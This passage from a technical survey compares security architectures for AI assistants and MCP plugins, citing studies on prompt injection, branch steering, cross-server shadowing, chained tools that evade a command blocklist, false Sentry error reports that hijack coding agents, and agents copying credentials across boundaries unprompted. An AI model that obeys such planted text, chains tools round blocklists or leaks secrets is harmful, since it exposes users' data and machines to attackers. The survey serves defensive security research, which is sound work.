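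Secrecy labels also address the leak in which a page gets the model to put a private document into a web address. The system can label each value with the people who may read it. If a doctor's letter is for the user and the doctor, and a budget is for the user and a partner, a summary of both is for the user alone:

{user, doctor} ∩ {user, partner} = {user}

The site's owner is not in that set, so the system blocks the request. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the user from sending the letter to a new doctor. Kim and colleagues describe a looser rule that permits such a message if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

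### When untrusted text decides the next step

Planning first works best when the plan doesn't depend on what the assistant finds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, make this precise. Let D be the possible states of the user's data, and S(d) the sequences of actions that complete the task in state d. A task is data-independent if one sequence works in every state:

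⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Copying the hotel's page into the trip notes is data-independent, because the steps are the same whatever the page contains. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the steps depend on the tasks listed, which may include sending an email one day and making a payment the next.

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, keeps the planner running between steps and stores untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass on without reading. If the planner reads one, its whole context is labeled untrusted, and the system blocks consequential actions such as sending an email outside the company. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that a context's label can quickly become too restrictive this way. Instead of reading a result itself, the planner can ask a quarantined model a narrow question about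 it. Whoever sets the policy may decide that a yes-or-no answer is safe to use where free text would not be. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but can't use it to send an instruction. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it doesn't defend against malicious ones, which are one of the attacks ACE was built to stop.

Another option is to write a plan with a branch for everything that might happen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that didn't run.

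Attackers can also exploit a plan's branches. Many plans include a step to close any cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. In this attack, which they call branch steering, every action was in the plan, but false information determined which branch the agent took and where it clicked. SPA's treatment of `if` statements would catch such a decision if it led to a restricted tool. But it is hard to write a rule for clicks, because a click might close a notice, delete a file or log in, depending on what is under the pointer.

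*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which adds constraints to each branch. The full system blocked every attack in its benchmark. When the protection aimed at each attack was switched off, 174 of 199 attacks succeeded, even though the plans still came from a trusted planner.

Some tasks require an agent to follow untrusted text, such as when a developer wants it to install a program using the instructions on the program's website. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that conservative labels can prevent such work, and that labels can spread until every piece of data carries all of them and they no longer distinguish anything. It suggests that signed documentation could justify a less restrictive label. That would help with a known publisher, but the plumber's invoice and most hotel pages have no signature for an assistant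 to check.

### Harmful content in permitted fields

Format checks can't catch a false value that has the right format. In ACE, Quick Ride can't change Metro Hail's fare, but it can report any number as its own. A false fare of $9 passes the check, and a plan that books the cheapest ride will book Quick Ride. SPA could reject the booking because it depends on an untrusted number, but the same rule would reject every booking based on a comparison of fares from outside sources, even when the fares are accurate.

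Free text is even harder to check. In IsolateGPT, the operators can check dates, whole numbers and web addresses automatically, but a sentence from one spoke goes to another spoke's model with the user as the main safeguard. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL's separation to a system of several agents. Each agent, including the one in charge, treats text that arrives through its tools as data that can't change its plan. This protects the order of steps, but a summary can still be false, and an agent or user who relies on it may do the wrong thing.

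Secrecy labels don't solve the code review leak from the DelegateGuard tests either. Once the worker's model has read the private code, its comment inherits the code's label whether or not the comment contains the secret, so the system must block every such comment or none.

The last permitted field is the user's screen. SPA can withhold text whose label breaks the display's policy, but an assistant that never showed untrusted text couldn't report the contents of a web page. If the policy allows web text, the hotel's page can include an instruction for guests to phone a certain number and confirm their card details. The assistant would display this under the cancellation terms, and the user might make the call.

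## Does separation stop privileges from spreading?

The four designs put the boundary between components in different places, but each relies on it to keep privileges from spreading. Android provides an early test of that idea, since it separated apps from one another long before language models had plugins.

### Android apps in 2011

Android isolates each app and gives it only the permissions the user has approved, such as camera access, but apps can still send one another messages. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) examined whether an app without a permission could use a message to make a more privileged app act on its behalf, which would make the privileged app a confused deputy.

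The researchers surveyed 872 apps: the 16 system apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They found that 320 (37 percent) held sensitive permissions and had a background component that any other app could contact. These apps were only potentially vulnerable, so the researchers searched the code of the system apps for paths from an incoming message to a protected function, and built attacks using the paths they found.

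They confirmed 15 vulnerabilities in 5 of the 16 system apps. The Settings app, for example, turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received a message from its own buttons, but it accepted the same message from any app. The search tool missed some kinds of path, so 15 is a minimum. None of the attacks broke Android's isolation, because they used only messages that it allows.

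Felt and colleagues proposed a defense called IPC Inspection (IPC stands for inter-process communication). When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, the operating system reduces D's permissions to those that both apps hold:

P(D) becomes P(D) ∩ P(R)

If a game that can't send text messages contacts a dialer app that can, the dialer loses that permission while it handles the game's request, and the game's permissions stay the same. Android starts a separate copy of the dialer for the request so that the game doesn't disrupt the one the user has open. The defense stopped every attack the researchers had found. Tallam's intersection rule for chains of agents uses the same operation.

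One of the defense's three drawbacks was that apps needed permissions they would never use themselves. Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, relied on another app to scan barcodes. Under IPC Inspection, Beer Cloud would have needed camera permission too, so users would have granted more permissions under a rule meant to contain them. Felt and colleagues suggested asking the user for temporary permission instead.

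Another drawback affected apps that can run only one copy, such as a music player that keeps track of a playlist. Each message from a less privileged app would reduce the player's permissions, and they would stay reduced until the player closed. The player could avoid this by accepting messages only from apps with all of its own permissions, but an app that recorded which songs the user had heard would then have needed four more permissions.

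The third drawback matters most for agents. IPC Inspection doesn't reduce an app's permissions when the app receives a reply. If it did, Beer Cloud would have lost its location permission when it received the barcode, because the scanner lacked that permission. Beer Cloud then couldn't have looked up nearby bars. The researchers knew that a malicious reply could lead a privileged app to do something harmful, but they thought such attacks were uncommon.

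Attacks on an agent come mainly through replies. The hotel's page reaches the household assistant as the reply to a `fetch` call, so IPC Inspection would allow the theft, just as the intersection rule does.

Felt and colleagues also considered grants and data tracking. They wanted a defense that didn't depend on developers, so they rejected grants, because a careless developer could write a deputy that used its own grant instead of the requester's. Tracking data through every app would have slowed programs more than tenfold, and the labels would have spread until they blocked too much. Speed matters less for agents, since a model call takes far longer than a label check, but spreading labels remain a problem in systems such as FIDES.

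### Attacks from one MCP server to another

In MCP, a hostile server can affect how the model uses another server's tools without sending that server a message. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to the protocol, calls this shadowing. For example, hidden text in one server's tool description could lead the model to add a secret recipient whenever it sends mail through a different server.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, measured how often such attacks work. Their January study used 847 attack scenarios: 312 adapted from InjecAgent, 398 adapted from AgentDojo, and 137 they wrote to test features of MCP. They ran the scenarios on three models that newer ones have since replaced (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B), using five servers for files, code repositories, databases, Slack messages and deliberately hostile behavior. For comparison, they gave the models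 equivalent tools through direct function calls, with the same planted text but no MCP.

The study also tested AttestMCP, its proposed extension to the protocol. AttestMCP requires each server to present a signed certificate stating what it may do, signs every message, marks sampling requests with their origin, and requires the user's permission before data passes between servers.

| Kind of attack | Success without MCP | With MCP | With AttestMCP |
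|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in a server's data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| From one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Through sampling | not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

In another test, an attacker controlled one server while the researchers varied how many servers the host had. The cascade rate is how often the attack also took over another server's operations.

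| Connected servers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 47.8% | 58.4% | 67.1% | 78.3% |
| Cascade rate | not applicable | 34.2% | 51.8% | 72.4% |

This rise fits the account of the household assistant's authority, since each extra server gives a successful attacker more tools.

The most useful comparison for the dispute over separation varies how strictly the host controls the flow of data between servers.

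| Isolation between servers | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in ordinary MCP | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User decides on each flow | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Strict, with no flow between servers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

In all three rows, only the host can call tools, so the first row is a test of one-way roles alone. Most cross-server attacks still succeeded in that test. The success rate fell when the host also restricted what one server's data could influence. Just telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the rate from 61.3 to 47.2 percent.

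*Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) reports a similar limit in practice. Developers who tried to isolate sessions gave each server its own namespace, but the namespaces were still part of a shared context.

Maloyan and Namiot also found that sampling attacks succeeded in 58.3 percent of cases with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4 percent with GPT-4o and 72.1 percent with Llama. Depending on the model, 42.1 to 61.2 percent leaked sensitive context, and 31.7 to 44.6 percent carried over into later sessions. None of the three hosts they examined, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, visibly distinguished a server's prompt from a user's. Of the 127 installation guides for MCP servers they surveyed, 73 percent had instructions to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity.

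### Problems with the MCP figures

The 8.7 percent cross-server attack rate that Maloyan and Namiot credit to AttestMCP is the figure for strict isolation. By default, AttestMCP asks the user about each flow, and their table gives a rate of 31.7 percent for that setting. Strict isolation also reduced task completion to 61.8 percent, so a user can't have both the 8.7 percent attack rate and the 87.4 percent completion rate. In real use, the default setting's attack rate may be higher than 31.7 percent, because the researchers assume that users review each request carefully.

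Their headline claim is that MCP raises attack success by 23 to 41 percent. The table shows increases of 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, so the claimed range omits the smallest increase and is wrongly given in percent. The overall figures are also inconsistent. Any mix of the four kinds of attack that gives 52.8 percent with ordinary MCP would give at least 13.8 percent with AttestMCP, not the reported 12.4 percent.

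They also make an error about the protocol. In their example of a server's opening message, the server declares sampling as one of its features. In MCP, the client declares sampling, to indicate that it will accept sampling requests. They describe an attack in which a server declares only data access and later requests a completion, and they treat this as an escalation of the server's declared rights. But a server has no sampling right to declare, and a host that doesn't want such requests can choose not to offer the feature.

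Maloyan and Namiot attribute MCP's higher attack rates, compared with direct function calls, to the lack of isolation between servers. But direct function calls have no such isolation either, and the model presumably read all the results in one context there too, so something else may have differed between the two setups. I therefore give more weight to the comparison of isolation levels within MCP than to the gap between 19.7 and 61.3 percent.

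*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) attributes the 78.3 percent figure to a different source: Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Both attributions give the same figure for the same number of servers, which suggests they come from one measurement, so the second shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Harmless tools that combine into an attack

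Two larger studies looked at published servers. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools from two marketplaces and a public list. They looked for the three abilities an attacker needs to steal private data: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. In the household assistant, the web, files and mail plugins each supply one of these.

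A language model first sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three reviewers checked its work, which left 5,666 suspect tools. The researchers then ran these in a real host, using fake secrets as markers where possible, to see whether each tool did what its description suggested. They confirmed this for 1,062 tools (8.7 percent of all tools) on 370 servers (27.2 percent of all servers).

| Ability | Tools | Servers |
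|---|---|---|
| Bring in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send data out | 190 | 96 |

Only two servers had all three abilities, so an attacker who wants to steal data usually needs tools from several servers. A host that connects those servers lets the attacker combine their tools. A reviewer who approved each server separately would have no reason to reject most of them, since fetching a page and sending mail are ordinary functions.

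The researchers built ten such combinations from popular servers, nine across different servers and one within a single Microsoft 365 server. They tried each ten times in Cursor, a code editor with an agent, and let it run tools without asking. Nine combinations leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The tenth combined web pages, work plans and a music collection, and the researchers think its tools had too little in common for the model to link them.

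The model mattered more than the host. Zhao and colleagues tested models across five hosts with three styles of planted text. DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75. A better model can evidently stop an attack that the architecture allows. But every model faced the same three styles, so the results don't show how GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet would fare against an attacker who kept adjusting the text.

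In *Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026), Zha, Li and colleagues studied combinations of tools within a single server. They collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025. Their program, SCAN-MCP, finds the code behind each tool, and a language model then proposes ways one tool's output or side effects could feed into another. Fixed rules discard implausible chains, and the model drafts a demonstration of each remaining flaw.

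One confirmed chain combines a tool that runs commands with a tool that writes files. The command tool refuses a list of dangerous commands but doesn't check the contents of scripts, so an attacker can have the file tool write a forbidden command into a script and then have the command tool run the script. Neither tool's code refers to the other, so a conventional analysis of which functions call which would find no connection.

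SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of suspected flaws, of which 8,422 (31 percent) involved chains of tools. To estimate how many were real, analysts tested all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124, including 19 of 20 chains. When they ran only the last tool in each of the 19 chains, the attack failed every time, so the danger came from the combination of tools. The sample's 95 percent confirmation rate for chains may not hold for all 8,422, because the 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers and none of the sampled chains came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers account for 30.9 percent of the chain reports.

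A boundary around each plugin doesn't affect these chains, because all the tools are on the same side of it. The AI Incident Database describes a demonstration with the same structure, in which a user had connected GitHub's MCP server to an account with a public and a private repository. Anyone could post an issue in the public repository, and text planted in an issue could steer an agent that also had access to the private one.

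### False error reports

A case from June 2026 shows the route between components in working software. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on research by Tenet Security, an AI agent security company. The research concerns Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Sites that use Sentry contain a public key for submitting reports, so an outsider can submit a false one.

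When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the latest errors, the agent fetches error reports through Sentry's MCP server. The agent can't tell a false report from a real one, so it may follow instructions planted in a false one as if they were repair advice. Any code it runs as a result has the developer's full privileges.

Tenet tested this against more than 100 real targets and reported an 85 percent success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent the attack. Tenet also found 2,388 organizations with keys an attacker could use. The company has an interest in the problem, but its results are a useful contrast to the perfect scores of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Those models had to resist an unrelated order on a web page, whereas the false error report contained the kind of advice the developer had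 asked the agent to act on.

Sentry's server called no other tools, so its role was the narrowest that one-way roles allow. A stranger's text still led to code running on the developer's machine.

Authority can also spread without the model's involvement. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server let customers manage their accounts through an AI assistant. The attacker exploited a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects.

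### Credentials that spread without an attacker

An agent can also spread authority while doing what the user wants. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave five models 147 tasks with eight trustworthy MCP servers and no planted instructions. They put fake passwords and keys in the files and databases, then checked whether these appeared in the agents' later tool calls.

Some tasks required copying everything, including secrets. Others asked only for a summary, report or script, which the agent could have produced without the secrets. In the second group, agents still moved credentials across a boundary in 11.5 to 41.3 percent of runs, depending on the model. The boundaries included those between servers, tools and folders. With GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 0 to 74.4 percent depending on the route, and data from web browsers was especially likely to leak.

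When a key is copied into a report, everyone who can read the report gains the key's privileges. In the best case, instructions to the model cut the rate to 0.3 percent, although the effect varied between models. That is a much larger reduction than Maloyan and Namiot got from an instruction, perhaps because no attacker was trying to override the instructions in this case.

### Which routes each design closes

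These cases involve five routes by which authority spreads, and the four designs differ in which ones they close.

| Route | One-way roles | Brokered use | Narrow grants | Isolation with controlled exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A component calls a more privileged one (Android) | closed | host decides | closed if the deputy uses the requester's grant | user or plan decides |
| Planted text leads the host to call a tool (MCP tests, Sentry) | open | open | limited to the grants the model holds | closed if the plan comes first |
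| Tools within one plugin combine (write and run) | open | open | closed if each tool's grant is narrow enough | closed only if the plan or labels cover each tool |
| The agent copies a credential (MCPHunt) | open | open | closed if the model can't read the credential | closed if the credential has a secrecy label |
| An intruder steals tokens from a server (Mittwald) | open | open | limited to what the tokens allow | open |

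One-way roles fully close only the Android route. This is useful because it removes a whole class of mistakes from plugin code, and a developer can't reopen the route by accident. Brokered use reopens it under the host's supervision, so the result depends on the host's rules. A host would repeat Android's mistake if it checked only whether the research plugin may call the mail plugin, and the mail plugin then used rights that the research plugin lacked.

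Narrow grants affect more routes, but they often reduce the damage without stopping the attack. If a coding agent could change only one project and had no network access, the false error report could still lead it to damage that project. The form of a grant may matter less than its scope. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) compared grants issued as handles with an access list at a gateway. In the main test, both blocked all 18 attacks and allowed all 25 legitimate tasks. In a separate test, both blocked personal data on a controlled channel when the recipient refused such data, but let the same data through as an ordinary argument.

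Planning before reading addresses the route that one-way roles leave open, and the low attack rate under strict isolation supports this. The Sentry case is harder because the task depends on the data the agent reads. A system that barred untrusted text from influencing commands would block the planted instructions, but also many of the repairs the developer asked for.

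## What separation costs in composed tasks

A host that blocks legitimate repairs along with planted instructions is safer but less useful. Most of the lost usefulness is in tasks that need several plugins.

Composability is the ability to combine plugins in ways their developers did not plan. Suppose the user asks the household assistant to find the hotel's cancellation deadline, check whether a letter from the clinic clashes with the trip, and email the answer to a sister. The task works even though the web plugin's developer did not plan for clinic letters, because the model carries information from one plugin to the next. Attacks also spread between plugins this way.

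Separation can make a composed task fail. It can also slow the task down and use more tokens (the units of text that model companies charge for), interrupt the user with permission prompts, or give developers more to write and maintain. Most published tests measure failures and delay, but few count prompts or developers' hours.

### Banning exchange and supervising it

Two published results seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues found that IsolateGPT worked as well as an assistant without isolation, but Maloyan and Namiot found that a strict ban on data flows between MCP servers cut task completion from 94.2 to 61.8 percent.

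IsolateGPT supervises exchange between plugins, while the strict ban forbids it. Maloyan and Namiot give the example of reading a settings file with one server and then querying a database with another. The ban makes this task impossible, but IsolateGPT's hub would pass the settings to the second server if the user agreed.

The size of the loss also depends on the tasks. If the ban stopped only those tasks that needed data to cross between servers, they made up about a third of the tasks that had worked before:

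(94.2 − 61.8) / 94.2 ≈ 0.34

A test of only composed tasks would have shown a far larger loss, and a test of only single-plugin tasks might have shown none.

Supervised exchange hurt performance in the MCP tests too, where completion fell to 87.4 percent when the user decided on each flow. IsolateGPT's tasks were probably easier. Wu and colleagues took 103 queries from benchmarks for LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. In 42 of them, the model extracted details from emails without any plugin. In another 40, it typed a word, using a single tool in 20 and a separate tool for each letter in the other 20. The last 21 were questions about a small database and required tools to work together.

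ACE, whose planner never sees plugin text, was later also run on the typing and database tests. The table shows the share of correct results and the average time.

| Test | No isolation (GPT-4) | IsolateGPT (GPT-4) | ACE (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, no plugin | 0.71 similarity to expected answer, 19.5 s | 0.70 similarity, 21.4 s | not tested |
| Typing, one tool | 100%, 32.0 s | 100%, 39.2 s | 95%, 11.7 s |
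| Typing, one tool per letter | 100%, 30.3 s | 100%, 65.3 s | 80%, 21.0 s |
| Database questions | 95%, 24.7 s | 95%, 49.3 s | 86%, 14.7 s |

IsolateGPT matched its baseline on every kind of task that used tools. But one of those tasks, typing a word letter by letter, is a weak test of composition because it involves no private data that a user might refuse to share.

Wu and colleagues also show that when the user declined to share stored personal information with the travel plugin, the plugin reported that it needed more information to book the flight. The user then had to supply the details by hand. The researchers consider this extra effort necessary to keep the user's medical history out of a flight booking.

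### Planning without knowing the tools

ACE got fewer tasks right than IsolateGPT in all three tests, but the two systems used different models. Without a run of GPT-4.1 on an unprotected assistant, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from ACE's design.

Some failures clearly come from the design. Li and colleagues describe a user who asked ACE to "find my future flight". The planner specified a hypothetical tool that searches for future flights by origin, destination and date. The installed plugin searched the user's existing reservations, which is probably what the user wanted. The model that matches hypothetical tools to real ones did not match the two descriptions, so the task failed. An ordinary assistant would have had the reservation tool in its context and could have worked out what the user meant.

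ACE keeps plugin descriptions away from the planner, so it also loses the help that honest descriptions provide. Li and colleagues suggest that users can recover some of this loss by giving more detail in their requests. That works for users who know what the plugins do, but part of an assistant's appeal is that users don't need to know this.

A task can also fail after matching succeeds. In another of their examples, a user asked for details of a Dropbox file. ACE found the right plugin, but the code it wrote to convert the plugin's response looked for the file size in the wrong place and crashed.

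On the InjecAgent tasks, where tool results contained planted instructions, ACE called the plugin the user needed in about 60 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model. With GPT-4o, most failures occurred in matching. With Qwen-2.5-72B, matching worked slightly more often, but nearly a third of the matched plans then failed to run. A better model could reduce both kinds of failure, but it would still have to plan without a list of the tools the user had installed.

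### Grants written for known tasks

AgentCap's effect on legitimate work was small. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, GPT-4o completed three fewer tasks with AgentCap (3.1 percentage points) and GPT-5.4 completed seven fewer (7.2 points). On 51 attack-free tasks built from InjecAgent, GPT-4o completed two fewer and GPT-5.4 one fewer. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of one or two tasks could be chance.

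When AgentCap refuses a call, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try another route. This may be why so few tasks failed.

But the researchers wrote each policy after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks. They froze the policies before the test and didn't tune them to the attacks. This makes the security results fairer but doesn't help with composability, because the researchers already knew which tools the tasks would combine. A household user who thinks of a new combination has no one at hand to write a policy for it.

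Progent, which has a model write the policy at run time, comes closer to that situation. With GPT-4o, it completed 68 percent of the attack-free AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78 percent for AgentCap, which uses hand-written policies, and about 81 percent without protection. Out of 97 tasks, Progent completed about 13 fewer than the unprotected agent, and AgentCap three fewer. Other differences between the two systems may explain part of that gap, but it suggests that tests with hand-written policies understate how much narrow grants reduce the completion of unplanned tasks.

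DelegateGuard caused no measured drop in completed tasks. It allowed all 45 legitimate actions in the main test. Tran-Truong and colleagues also ran whole workflows with one worker, a chain of agents, and agents sharing memory, and all the legitimate workflows finished. They also tested a different monitor, which blocked any message containing the secret. It stopped every leak but let only 20 percent of the legitimate tasks finish, because users often ask for confidential information about their own affairs.

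The grants again suited the tasks because they came from templates written for those workflows. The researchers also tested incorrect templates. In three of the eleven configurations, all 45 legitimate actions failed. One of the three left out only the permission to transmit. A request that no template anticipated could easily fail in the same way.

### Delay, tokens and 27 exchanges

Wu and colleagues report that IsolateGPT added less than 30 percent to the response time for 78 of 103 queries (75.73 percent). This understates the delay for composed tasks, because 62 of the queries used at most one tool. On average, IsolateGPT added 10 percent to the response time for emails, 22 percent for typing with one tool, 116 percent for typing with several tools, and 99 percent for database questions. At the 90th percentile of all queries, the extra time was 1.24 times the baseline, so the response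 took more than twice as long.

Planning and looking up stored information caused nearly all of the extra delay. In the tests with a tool for each letter, the hub accounted for 17 percent of the added time and the spokes for 80 percent. The hub searched all available plugins for suitable ones. Each spoke's model then planned again, with every function in the system listed in its context in case it needed one. The tools themselves ran in a few milliseconds.

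Much of this overhead is avoidable. The tests started every spoke from scratch, but a working assistant could keep spokes running between requests. Wu and colleagues also suggest running some steps in parallel and showing each spoke only the functions it is likely to need. In a sample of about ten queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much as the baseline.

ACE's times are much shorter, but much of the difference probably comes from its newer model, so they don't show that its architecture is faster. Even the unprotected assistant took 32.0 seconds with GPT-4 to type a word with one tool, nearly three times as long as ACE took with GPT-4.1.

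ACE's costs grow differently because it uses a model to check every imagined tool against every installed plugin. A plan with 5 imagined tools on a host with 100 plugins needs up to 500 checks. Running them in batches limits the delay, but they still cost money. With GPT-4.1, the average cost per query rose from 1 cent with one tool installed to 27 cents with 26.

Grant monitors take almost no time to run. Each AgentCap check takes under 0.2 milliseconds, and each DelegateGuard check takes one or two microseconds. These figures exclude the time and tokens a model uses when it retries after a refusal.

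Companies face a similar choice when they divide an agent into services. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, divide such systems into ten areas of responsibility, including access control, coordination, the model, stored knowledge and tools. They used this design to build an agent for investment managers. In their worked example, a manager asks what the carbon intensity of a portfolio of four semiconductor companies is and which holdings contribute most to it.

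Answering the question took 27 messages. Three carried the question in and the answer out. Another 14 were the requests and replies for seven tool calls, two for definitions and five for calculations. The remaining ten were the requests and replies for five model calls. Across seven questions, the total ranged from 5 messages, for a question the agent declined, to 41, for a comparison between two years.

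Most of these exchanges would happen without separation, because any agent that answered the question this way would call its model five times and its tools seven times. Separation matters when each exchange has to cross a network, because every crossing takes time and can fail. If one exchange in a thousand failed, with no retries, a question with 27 exchanges would fail about 2.7 percent of the time, and one with 41 about 4 percent.

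Yu and colleagues therefore recommend physical separation only where components need different credentials, levels of trust, capacity or release schedules. Model services and tools that act on the outside world usually qualify. Other components can run together, provided it stays clear which one is responsible for each decision and where checks happen. In the household assistant, the payments plugin would run in its own process, while two plugins from the same firm that use the same account could share one. The researchers did not measure how their division compares with others in speed or cost.

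### How often people say yes

Composed tasks also produce more permission prompts. Because IsolateGPT requires permission for both the request and the answer, a task with four exchanges can produce eight prompts unless the user has given lasting permission. Li and colleagues object that this causes fatigue in tasks with many steps, though they did not measure it. Wu and colleagues granted every permission automatically in their timing tests, so the 49.3 seconds for a database question excludes the time a user would spend reading prompts.

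The best recent data on real prompts come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, more than the 93 percent that Kim and colleagues cite.

In a controlled study, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

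The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly people do. Even so, the true rate would have to be several times higher for a prompt to be the main barrier between plugins.

Maloyan and Namiot's 31.7 percent attack rate for user-approved flows holds only if users review prompts carefully. If every attack produced a prompt and users refused 13.6 percent of them, about 53 percent of attacks would succeed, not far below the 61.3 percent without isolation. IsolateGPT depends less on careful review, because so few attacks reached a dialog that even a user who approved everything would be safer than with the ordinary assistant.

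Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. A design that depends on frequent consent may therefore end up running actions without it.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger, so this doesn't show that they would notice an attack. The difference does suggest that people read a plan more closely than one of many repeated requests to run a command. A host could therefore show the whole plan once, ask again only before actions that can't be undone, and block the rest without asking.

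### Work for developers

Reducing permission prompts usually means someone has to write more rules. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that sandboxing a coding agent is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because every new ability needs configuring.

For AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had to give every tool an action, a resource and a list of permitted purposes. They also marked which arguments needed protection and which outputs to distrust, and decided which permissions no agent may hold together. A policy with *n* permissions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Their customer service policy has eight permissions and 28 pairs, six of them forbidden, and their banking policy has 11 permissions and 55 pairs, nine of them forbidden. A person has to decide which combinations are dangerous, though software can check the pairs for mistakes.

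Those decisions conflict with composability. A rule against both reading private files and emailing outsiders in the same task would stop an attacker from stealing a document through the household assistant, but it would also stop the user from emailing the trip notes to a sister. Someone could add an exception for the sister, but only if somebody had anticipated the task or it had already failed.

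One-way roles require the least of this work, but none of these researchers reports how many hours it took, so it is the hardest cost to compare.

### No common test

Nobody appears to have compared all four positions using the same current models, tasks and attacks. IsolateGPT's results come from GPT-4, ACE's from several models including GPT-4.1, and AgentCap's from GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. DelegateGuard's main model-based tests used small open models. The tasks range from typing words to office workflows. Brokered use has only been demonstrated, with no figures for completion, delay or attacks.

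The comparison by Maloyan and Namiot comes closest, because it varies isolation on the same set of tasks. But it covers only MCP with different data-flow rules, it uses models that newer ones have replaced, and its figures have the inconsistencies described above.

A useful test would include an unprotected host and report completed tasks, time, tokens, approval prompts and successful attacks for every design. Real people would have to answer the prompts, since automatic approval hides the delay and the mistakes. Most importantly, the organizers would have to keep the tasks secret until the developers had finished their policies, because otherwise the test would cover only combinations the developers had planned for.

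## What has to enforce the separation

All four designs depend on plugins observing the separation between providers and consumers, but designers disagree about what should enforce it. Some rely on a contract in code, meaning an interface that every plugin is supposed to use. Others want a separate process, the protocol, or the operating system to stop a plugin that ignores the contract.

### A contract between vendors and features

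The contract's advantages are easy to see in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people connect to their chat apps, email and files. OpenClaw's *Adding capabilities (contributor guide)* forbids contributors to connect a feature directly to one company's service. They must first define, in OpenClaw's core, a typed contract that fixes the form of requests and responses. OpenClaw's term for such a contract is "capability", which is another meaning of that word.

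Image generation works like this:

1. The core defines a contract called `ImageGenerationProvider`.
2. Eleven vendor plugins, including those for Google, OpenAI and xAI, register against it. Each handles its own vendor's logins and request formats.
3. A feature that needs a picture calls a shared helper, `api.runtime.imageGeneration.generate`.
4. The core picks a vendor and decides what to do if that vendor fails.

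The feature's code doesn't mention any vendor, so a user can switch vendors without changes to the feature, and a new vendor can join by registering. A plugin can also be both a provider and a consumer. For example, OpenClaw's voice-call plugin provides tools for phone calls and uses the shared speech and transcription helpers, without importing code from the vendors of those services.

Contracts also make testing easier. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, the registry reports malformed registrations and duplicate names as plugins load. Automated tests check that the plugins shipped with OpenClaw register what they should.

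DSH, a harness from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, takes the idea further. A harness is the software around a model that builds its context, runs its tools and keeps its records. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) counts about 230 plugins in DSH's source code. A consumer in DSH asks for a service by a fixed key and never imports the plugin behind it. When a plugin reloads, DSH undoes its old registrations. Even the loop that calls the model and runs its tools is a plugin, and a developer can replace it by changing the configuration.

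A team that writes all its own plugins may need no more separation than this. Its main problem is change, and a contract lets it replace one part without breaking the others.

### Plugins with the host's authority

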